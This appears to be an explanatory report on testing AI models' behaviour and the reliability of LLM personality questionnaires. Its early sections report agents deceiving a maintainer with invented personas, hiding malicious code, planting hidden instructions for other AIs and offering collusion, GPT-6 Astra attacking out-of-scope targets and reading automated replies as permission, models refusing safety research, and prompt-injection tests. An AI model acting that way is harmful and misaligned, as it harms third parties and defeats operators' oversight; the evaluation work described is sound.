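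In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up, and left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge.

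The report gives enough figures to work out rates for two of the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Counting runs is better than counting actions, since most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. The 21% figure is still uncertain. Its 95% range would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so one bad run may have made others more likely. The five models with no recorded misconduct averaged only nine runs each. By the calculation in the first section, a model could misbehave in more than a quarter of such runs and still have a 5% chance of showing no misconduct in nine.

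The setup also pushed the agents towards breaking the rules. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within them. This resembles the closed-off scenarios in the blackmail dispute, except that AISI created the situation by accident. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, though, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still broke the rules.

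AISI stresses that the public cannot use these models in this configuration, which matters for estimating the danger to customers. But the classifiers are filters around the model, and switching them off does not change its training. The runs therefore show what Mythos 5 sometimes attempts when no filter stops it, but not how many of those attempts the filters would have blocked. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it is unsure how far the agent believed it was acting in the real world.

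### A simulated attack as a deliberate test

Two months later AISI deliberately tested for the same kind of conduct, in a simulation where no real person could receive the messages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 28 September. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Before its release, GPT-6 Astra carried such an attack through to the end, against targets outside the test's scope, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed one. AISI had again switched off Astra's cyber classifiers.

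The two percentages fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, which is the smallest number of runs that gives both percentages if each model had the same number. If AISI did use 48 runs per model, the 95% range is about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be luck. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, because when two models that are equally likely to attack produce three attacks between them, all three will come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

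AISI then changed the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, in case Astra had misunderstood its limits. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra would therefore rank as the most careful of the three on how often it checks with its operator, but the worst on completed attacks. A single obedience score would merge these measures and hide the risk an operator most needs to know about, that Astra may treat a vague reply as permission to attack.

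AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It also acknowledges that a test based on earlier incidents can only find known kinds of failure. For example, before July 2026 almost no one would have thought to measure how often a model invents colleagues to vouch for its code.

### Sabotage tests and changes to the surroundings

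Other AISI studies were designed to measure propensity. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute gave models AI safety research tasks and watched for sabotage, such as secretly doing the work badly. It found no sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5.

However, the unreleased Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to join research they described as inappropriate or concerning. An open refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage, since the researcher knows about it and can give the work to someone else. But a laboratory planning to use these models for safety research would still want to know how often they refuse. AISI calls the absence of sabotage "initial evidence" and accepts that a model might misbehave only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or after some trigger that the test did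 not contain.

*Propensity Inference* (2026), another AISI paper, examines the causes of unsanctioned behaviour. It uses ablation, which means removing or changing one feature of a situation at a time and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. Conflicts between the model's goal and its operator's wishes made unsanctioned behaviour more frequent, and so did threats to the model. The paper builds on earlier work by Lynch and his colleagues, and its findings agree with theirs.

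A result that shows how the rate of a behaviour changes with conditions is more useful to an agency than the rate alone. The agency cannot recreate AISI's test environment, but it can check whether its own system threatens the model or gives it conflicting goals, and it may be able to remove the threat or conflict. Such a result is also evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed character. If the rate changes with the environment, a score from one environment partly reflects that environment as well as the model.

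AISI applies the same approach to conversation. A study it published in April 2026 found that the wording of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is, meaning how much it tells users what they want to hear. RealityTest, a benchmark from June, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. These behaviours matter to an agency that uses AI to write to the public, though they get less attention than hacking.

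### Foreign models, chemistry questions and the Livermore tests

CAISI has also assessed Chinese models. NIST lists an evaluation of several leading DeepSeek models and another, in April 2026, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In the first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material an agent was working on. Agents built on a DeepSeek model followed these instructions far more often than agents built on American models. This is a behavioural result, but it concerns what an outsider can make a model do. A joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, examined its hacking capability.

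DualChem, Scale AI's set of chemistry questions, comes closer to measuring unprompted judgement. According to FedScoop, it uses realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose instead of the openly harmful requests that earlier benchmarks concentrated on. One might be about a process for making a protein that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

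The models Scale tested gave questions significantly different seriousness ratings than the experts did. They also usually answered the questions they had flagged as dual-use. I would hesitate to call this misconduct, because most people who ask how to make a protein have a good reason, and a chemist would answer many of these questions too. But an agency could not treat a model's dual-use flag as a sign that the model would withhold information.

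Lawrence Livermore's work is mostly about robustness. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform the laboratory developed with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers can upload a model, run attacks on it, and measure how easily an attacker can manipulate it or extract information. Every model faces comparable attacks, so a utility can see how much more robust one option is than another. These security results would not show whether a model left alone with a difficult task would start breaking rules.

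Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory joined TrustLLM, a 2024 academic project led by Lehigh University that is the closest any national laboratory has come to a general profile of AI models. The project tested 16 models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on 30 public datasets. According to the laboratory, the framework has eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The team found transparency and accountability difficult to measure.

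Most models in TrustLLM refused to reveal private information when told to follow a privacy policy. The best model at identifying stereotypes was right only 65% of the time. Some models had inflated safety scores because they also refused harmless requests, which the team called over-alignment. A profile therefore needs more than one number, since a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe but be useless.

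Several of the tests measure ability, although their dimensions sound like traits. A model that can recognise a stereotype could still write prejudiced letters. The privacy test comes closer to measuring conduct, since it records whether the model reveals the information. All of the models tested are now long out of date, and answers to questions are weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it works for hours with tools.

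The findings of a second Livermore paper from the same year have held up better. Companies often compress a model to run it faster on cheaper hardware, for example by storing its weights with less precision. The researchers applied five compression methods to leading models and found that trustworthiness scores changed with the method and degree of compression. At the same level of compression, some models did better on ethics and fairness but worse on privacy. An agency that buys a compressed model therefore cannot assume that the original model's scores still apply.

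Japan, Singapore and South Korea have institutes that take part in an international network with the British and American ones. A joint exercise that AISI reported in July 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Exercises like this compare methods across countries and cover particular risks, but they do not provide a published profile of how a given model tends to behave. The three institutes may have produced such profiles separately.

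### From a rate to a trait

OpenAI and AISI have both tested whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits, and they got opposite results when comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra respects boundaries better than Sol, citing a new set of tests and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

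OpenAI has an interest in presenting its new product as the safer one. But Socket notes that the company's own technical document on Astra also reports outside tests in which the model attempted such attacks. Both sets of figures may be right, because the tests differed in their tasks, their instructions and what they counted as going too far. Astra may well keep to a clearly marked target better than Sol does, but be more willing to attack other people's software when that is a way to reach its goal.

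If so, "stays within its limits" is too broad a description for either model. A rate such as 29.2% describes one version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, in AISI's simulation and under AISI's scoring rule. A tester could call it a trait only after showing that Astra also exceeds its limits more often than other models in settings that differ in the task, the tools and the wording of the rules. In OpenAI's results, which are the obvious first check, the order of the two models is reversed.

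## Whether a model keeps the same profile

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the opposite order when the test changed. Scores can also change when the same tester repeats a test on the same model. Until the tester knows by how much, a difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that the models differ.

Testers can check a language model's reliability by repeating a test in several ways. They can send exactly the same text again, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order or wording of the questions, whether earlier questions stay in the conversation, or the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. They can also change the system prompt, or retest after the developer releases a new version. A profile may stay the same under some of these changes and not others, so a claim that a model's personality is stable is incomplete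 unless it includes what was changed.

### The size of the error

When many people take a test twice, the test-retest correlation, *r*, is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and 0 if the first scores are no guide to the second. Together with the standard deviation (SD) of scores in the group, it gives the standard error of measurement, which is how far a single score typically strays from the average that the same respondent would get over many repetitions:

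standard error = SD × √(1 − *r*)

Suppose that agreeableness scores across a group of models have an SD of 0.6 on a five-point scale, and that *r* is 0.5. The standard error is 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42, and the 95% band is about ±0.83. A model that scores 3.8 could therefore have a long-run average anywhere from 3.0 to 4.6, and many differences between models are smaller than that range. Comparing two models is harder because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.42, or 0.6, so the scores would have to differ by nearly 1.2 points before a tester could rule out chance at the 95% level.

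The correlation is also roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents. The rest is variation in each respondent's scores from one test to the next, and the formula gives its size. A tester with only one model can therefore estimate this error directly, by running the test many times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* did this for three OpenAI models, running the Big Five Inventory 20 times on each. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

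| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

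Each of the three models describes itself as agreeable fairly consistently, but their agreeableness scores do not distinguish them. Their averages differ by 0.03, while a single score for GPT-4o has a 95% band of about ±0.63. Conscientiousness scores distinguish the models better. GPT-5 averages 0.57 higher than GPT-4o, and by a rough calculation from the table, differences between the models account for 70% of the variation in single scores.

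People differ from one another much more than these models do. An error of 0.3 hardly matters when a psychologist compares two people from a population with a standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.9, but it can be as large as the difference between two chatbots. A questionnaire that is reliable for people may therefore be unreliable for models, even if each model answers it at least as consistently as a person would.

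### Reordering and rewording the questions

Speed found that GPT-3.5's scores changed between sessions but could not say why. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, supervised by Rish and Dumas, varied the possible causes one at a time in a much larger study, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. It used two of Speed's tests, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which have 71 questions in total. The paper covers 25 models by one of its counts and 29 by another, ranging from 1 billion parameters to more than 600 billion. The longer list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose sizes are not public.

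Most runs used temperature 0, at which the software always picks the most probable word, so chance had almost no effect on the answers. The researchers put the questions in 250 random orders and, in a separate experiment, worded each question in 100 ways. They calculated how much the answer to each question varied.

Changing only the order of the questions changed the answers considerably. A model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so a model that has just agreed that it worries a lot has that answer in its context when it answers the next question. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the order made no difference.

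Larger models gave steadier answers, but even for those above 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A trait score in this inventory averages at least eight questions, so if their errors were independent, its standard deviation would be about 0.1. The errors are probably not independent when each answer influences the next, so the true figure lies between the two. Tosato and colleagues point out that some of the steadiness of large models may be an artefact, because their scores are more extreme and a model that already rates itself close to 5 on kindness has little room to vary.

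Two changes that might be expected to steady the answers gave mixed results.

- **Reasoning before answering** increased the variation in most cases. The open GPT-OSS models varied more with each step up in reasoning effort, and the Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning switched on. In several of these models the probability of the chosen answer rose at the same time, so a model could be nearly certain of its rating on each run and still give different ratings on different runs. The researchers suggest that it reaches different conclusions because it writes a different justification each time.
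- **Keeping earlier questions in the conversation** made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much less so. The larger group had only four models. A signed-rank test on four pairs of values cannot give a *p*-value below 0.125, and the paper reports one below 0.001, so the test must have counted individual questions, not models. The effect is real in those four, but it may not hold for large models in general.

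Rewording the questions made the four large models less consistent than reordering did, but had no clear effect on the smaller ones. The researchers also replaced items that make little sense for a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so odd questions about human life cannot be the main cause of the variation.

Telling models to play a character also changed their average scores, as it had in Speed's run with a negative persona. Scores on the dark traits rose when models played an antisocial character and fell when they played a teacher. Models answered more consistently as a Buddhist monk than as the ordinary assistant, and less consistently as a character with schizophrenia.

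Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but their data cannot support a conclusion that broad. They measured questionnaire ratings and acknowledge that they did not observe any other behaviour.

### Temperature

Temperature seems to matter less than wording. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave a 60-question inventory to six small models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism fell (*r* = −0.59) and extraversion increased (*r* = 0.50), while the other three traits showed no significant trend.

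The researchers asked each question only once at each temperature, and found the answers fairly steady up to about 0.5 and erratic above it. Purely random ratings from 1 to 5 average 3, so trait scores drift towards the middle of the scale as answers become more random, which may explain some of the trend. For the OpenAI models in the table above, temperature changed the spread of the scores but had little effect on the averages. An agency that fixes a low temperature can probably ignore this source of error if the test used the same setting.

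### Changing the job

Agencies will rarely ask a model to rate statements about itself. They will use it to draft letters or reports, and any preferences it has will show up in that work. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes those preferences.

The researchers gave five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a total of more than 1.2 million choices between two options. Sometimes the model received only the question. Otherwise the researchers told it that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that it had to choose in order to complete the piece. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing.

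In one set of choices, models chose among 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts. Of the 300 comparisons, 37% showed a statistically significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smallest Llama was the least sensitive, with 15.

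They then reworded the prompts and varied the temperature on Llama 3.3 70B. On this model, too, changing the context had produced differences, in 37% of comparisons. Rewording did so in 10% and varying the temperature in 5%. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of comparisons by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. A developer who reports that a model's preferences stay the same when prompts are reworded has therefore tested one of the milder changes.

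All five models favoured richer countries more when asked the bare question than they did on average across the contexts, and favoured poorer countries more when writing the video script. The bare question is therefore one more context that affects the results, not a neutral baseline, though testers commonly leave the context empty in the belief that this shows the model as it is.

The other set of choices covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI system avoiding shutdown. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. For example, the models consistently ranked nuclear war as worse than a small debt. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a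 given region, for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio somewhat overstates the instability, because noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, which is still large for a number that other researchers had presented as a fixed property of a model.

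In a smaller experiment, the team had nine models write 2,500 texts each and scored the texts on the Big Five. The order of the models on each trait changed with the context. But the median difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points, so small shifts were enough to reorder them, and personality rankings can change over time even if no model has changed much.

A model's profile can also vary with language. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* describes a study that ran a Big Five questionnaire 30 times per language on five chatbots. The differences it cites are tiny: ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that two profiles of the same model were more alike when both were in the same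 language than when the languages differed, though the model remained recognisable in both languages.

The differences may be easier to notice in conversation. Anthropic analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users gave its Claude models tasks that required judgement. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* gives the example of a business plan, which could meet with encouragement in Hindi and demands for evidence in Russian. However, a Claude model labelled the conversations, and the four scales Anthropic derived from those labels account for only about 15% of the variation left after allowing for the topic, the task and the user's own values.

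### Studies that found stable profiles

Another study, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, found much steadier profiles. Sophie Körner and her colleagues gave personality questionnaires in German to 70 people and seven models, including two versions of ChatGPT. Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?* reports that each model took the tests ten times and described itself fairly consistently. The models rated themselves as more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than the people did.

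The Mainz team also repeated the test after a day. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* gives a correlation of 0.88 for the Big Five, which the researchers considered comparable to human results. But Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) mentions only one chatbot in connection with the retest. If only one was retested, the correlation presumably compares that chatbot's answers or trait scores on the two days. It cannot show whether chatbots keep their positions relative to one another, as a human test-retest correlation does for people. A chatbot that always rates itself high on kindness and low on worry would get a high correlation even if every other chatbot gave the same ratings.

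Newer models are also steady when they have a fixed character to play. In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), eight models answered a Big Five questionnaire twice in assigned roles. When nothing happened in between, the trait scores of five of them, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changed by only 0.04 to 0.08 points on average. When the character went through a life event before the second questionnaire, the scores of all eight models changed more, and those of the same five changed by 0.10 to 0.16. This is close to the experiment that Speed did not run, and it supports the suspicion that much of GPT-3.5's variation came from inventing a new person in each session.

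The strongest evidence for a stable tendency comes from models' decisions rather than their self-descriptions. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three simulated tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients need treatment, and dividing money between safe and volatile investments. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted its decisions into five grades from cautious to aggressive, then fitted a curve relating the grades to the danger ratings. A higher curve means the model takes more risk at the same level of perceived danger. This distinguishes a model that accepts more risk from one that takes risks because it underestimates the danger.

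Most models gave very similar results when given the same situation 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's danger ratings barely varied, and when its ratings were similar, it made the same grade of decision 99.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Qwen3-Max's decisions were consistent, but its danger ratings in the drone task had a standard deviation of about half their average.

Five of the six models also ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious in the other two tasks, and the researchers left it out when they reported perfect agreement. The agreement is unlikely to be luck, although dropping the case that doesn't fit is normally a bad sign. Five models would fall into the same order in three unrelated tasks by chance about once in 14,400 times, and being free to choose which of the six to drop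 raises that to at most once in 2,400.

A buyer cannot know in advance which model will be the exception. Grok 4 was the most cautious of the six models on triage, but that result would have badly misled an operator deciding whether to let it fly drones. The models' ranking by how strongly they reacted to rising danger also changed between tasks, so only part of the risk profile carried over.

### How both findings can be true

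These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the researchers held different things constant. A score on one run can be written as the sum of three parts:

score = the model's overall average + the effect of this prompt + the chance error of this run

The Mainz team repeated the run with the same prompt, which measures only chance error. Tosato and colleagues, and Trhlik and colleagues, changed the prompt, so their results also include the prompt's effect. A model can have a small chance error and a large prompt effect. It will then give nearly the same profile each time under one prompt, and a different but equally stable profile under another.

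Averaging over many runs under one prompt reduces the chance error but not the prompt effect. Suppose each has an SD of 0.3 points. The average of a hundred runs under one prompt then appears accurate to 0.03 points, but as an estimate of the model's average across prompts it is off by about 0.3, because all the runs share the same prompt effect. Splitting the hundred runs evenly across ten prompts reduces that error to about 0.1.

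An agency that will use only one prompt doesn't need the average across prompts and should use all its test runs on that one. An agency that uses the model for several jobs is better off testing each of them a little than one of them thoroughly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that the tightly controlled conditions that produce the most repeatable scores may be the least like ordinary use. A model's habit of agreeing with every statement can also make its scores repeatable.

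### When the developer changes the model

Averaging over more tests of an old version cannot remove differences introduced by a new one. The OpenAI models in the table above cover several years of one product line. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, self-rated extraversion fell by 0.68 points and conscientiousness rose by 0.63, while the other traits moved by 0.15 or less. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites an older result in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months across two versions.

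Conversational style can change faster. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored OpenAI's chat models on how strongly their answers show various traits, with GPT-4o as the zero point. Wordiness fell from 0.23 in GPT-5-Chat to −0.85 in GPT-5.1-Chat, then rose to −0.58 in GPT-5.3-Chat. The tendency to engage actively with the user dropped from 0.53 to about zero, then partly recovered. Among Claude models, the largest shift in each trait averaged only 0.13. Even so, Anthropic's study of real conversations found that Opus 4.6 answered directly and kept to the task, while its successor, Opus 4.7, more often questioned users' assumptions and warned of risks unprompted.

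Those models had different names, but a profile can also change under a single name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which the provider can point at an updated model. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the same paper, none of the earlier studies of such drift states how small a change its method could detect, which makes a finding of "no change" hard to interpret.

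Even a dated version name may not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge of an agent that adapts to its judge, and measured how closely the two were linked. The link averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation, but the zeros could also come from a fault in the test software or in the connection to the model.

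An approval based on an earlier profile therefore covers only the version that the agency tested. The agency can use the old profile as a baseline for a new version if it keeps the same questions, system prompt and settings. With 20 runs on each version and an SD of 0.32, the figure for GPT-4o's agreeableness, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, so the agency could detect a shift of about 0.2 points. Rechecking for rare misconduct takes more runs. The agency needs 300 from the new version, all without misconduct, before it can put an upper limit of 1% on the rate.

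The agency can do none of this unless it knows the model has changed. It can specify the exact version in the contract, require notice of updates, and rerun a short test on a schedule in case the notice never comes. If it runs an open model on its own machines, nobody else can replace the weights, but its staff can still change the model's behaviour by rewriting the system prompt.

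## What a questionnaire score measures

An agency that fixes the model version, prompt and settings may get the same score every time, but that consistency doesn't show that a questionnaire labelled "honesty" measures honesty. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the property it is named after, and establishing it requires a different kind of evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from comparing tests. Two questionnaires about the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with questionnaires about other traits (discriminant validity). If a model's kindness, curiosity and anxiety scores all rise and fall together, they probably have a single cause, which may be none of the three traits. A score should also be related to a criterion, something the trait is supposed to affect.

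### Agreeing with everything, and looking good

Some people agree with nearly any statement, a habit called acquiescence. If agreeing always raised the score, these people would score high on every trait, so questionnaire designers reverse some of the statements. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, reproduces statements from the Big Five Inventory. Agreeing with "is depressed, blue" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "is relaxed, handles stress well" lowers it, because the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. A person who answers 5 (strongly agree) to both gets a 5 and a 1, which average to a neutral 3.

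Social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks good, is harder to detect. Someone who wants to look calm will deny being depressed and claim to handle stress well, but a calm person gives the same answers. Psychologists therefore add lie scales, like the one GPT-3.5 failed at Sandia, or make people choose between two equally flattering statements.

Social desirability is a particular worry with language models because post-training rewards answers that people like. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Most job applicants would want to present the same profile. The scores cannot show whether the models are agreeable or have only learned to describe themselves that way.

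### The arithmetic behind Sandia's 3.25

Acquiescence could produce a number as steady as Sandia's neuroticism score. The version of the inventory that Speed cites has 44 statements, and Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, explain that the score for each trait is the average of its 1-to-5 ratings. With three of the eight neuroticism statements reversed, a respondent who answers 4 throughout gets:

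(5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 8 = 26 / 8 = 3.25

Speed did not make this calculation. More generally, answering *a* to every item gives a score of 2.25 + *a*/4, so a respondent who answers 5 throughout scores 3.5. A score slightly above the middle of the scale could come from a slightly anxious respondent or from one who agrees regardless of the content.

However, GPT-3.5's individual answers varied, so uniform agreement cannot be the whole explanation. The change in its extraversion score is further evidence against it. Extraversion also has eight statements, three of them reversed, so answering 4 to every statement would have kept that score at 3.25 too.

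Chance is not a convincing explanation either. GPT-3.5 scored 3.25 in all five of its runs, and so did GPT-4, Samson and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Even if each later score had a one-in-five chance of matching the first, all seven would match only about once in 78,000 times. A mistake in adding up the answers could explain the pattern, though there is no evidence of one. Someone would have to check the individual answers before treating the score as a sign of a stable trait.

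### The strongest case for validity

The most thorough attempt to validate personality tests for language models is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The team, from Google DeepMind, Cambridge and other universities, tested 18 models, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their framework in 2025.

To calculate a correlation, a researcher needs many respondents who differ from one another. The team created them by giving each model 50 short biographies, including one of a blogger with a saltwater aquarium and a peanut allergy. Combining these with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each rated 419 statements, one at a time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The statements came from two Big Five questionnaires (the 300-item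 IPIP-NEO and the 44-item one used at Sandia) and from 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity.

The table gives results for some of the models. Convergence is the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. The gap is how far that correlation exceeds the correlations with other traits, and the team required a gap of at least 0.40.

| Model | Convergence | Gap |
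|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction training | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

All six models without instruction training (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) failed. Among the twelve with it, larger models generally did better, and five reached the required gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the model that Speed tested, fell short because its scores on the two questionnaires agreed well for each trait but did not separate one trait from another clearly enough.

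Scores on related tests mostly correlated as they do in people. In most of the larger instruction-trained models, simulated respondents who scored higher on agreeableness described themselves as less aggressive, and those who scored higher on openness described themselves as more creative. But aggression and creativity were also measured by questionnaire, so these results show that a model's statements about itself are consistent with each other, not that an agreeable model behaves less aggressively.

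The team also had four models write social media posts in assigned personalities. The assignments covered nine levels of each of the five traits, from extremely low to extremely high, and the team rated all four models as excellent at matching the text to the assignment. This is evidence that the scores describe something beyond the questionnaire. However, the prompts told the models which personality to play, so the posts show that a model can maintain a personality across two kinds of task, but not how it writes when none is assigned.

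The same limit applies to the correlations, which compare 1,250 characters played by one model, GPT-4o. The two questionnaires rank those characters in nearly the same order, but this doesn't show whether they can distinguish GPT-4o from a competitor. An agency choosing between the two models needs to know that.

### Fifty-six models with no assigned character

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared models in this way in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treated each of 56 instruction-trained models as one respondent, without assigning it a biography. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model answered the 300-item inventory, for which the researchers also had answers from 20,993 people.

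The analysis treats each answer as a sum of parts. On a scale whose midpoint is 3:

answer = 3 ± (trait − 3) + bias + noise

The sign is plus for an ordinary statement and minus for a reversed one. Bias is a respondent's tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the statement's content. It pushes answers to both kinds of statement in the same direction, while a trait pushes them in opposite directions. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both.

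For each respondent, the researchers averaged the answers to ordinary and reversed statements separately. They then calculated the correlation, *r*, between the two averages across respondents. Bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the stable differences between respondents. For neuroticism, *r* was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

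Five models gave the same number for every statement in the inventory, but they don't explain this result, because the share is still about 78% to 87% without them. Trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain it either, because the correlations hardly changed when the researchers used only reversed statements without a negation.

### How a bias can look like a reliable trait

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, or how strongly the answers to its statements correlate. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when the correlation is strong. A steady preference for high numbers also makes answers correlate, provided that most statements are scored in the same direction.

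Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 scales and tasks, covering the five personality traits and 24 measures of risk-taking. For models, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with internal consistency. Measures with few or no reversed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists normally call good or excellent, but on balanced measures consistency fell to around zero. In people, the same correlation was only −0.41, and balanced scales remained consistent.

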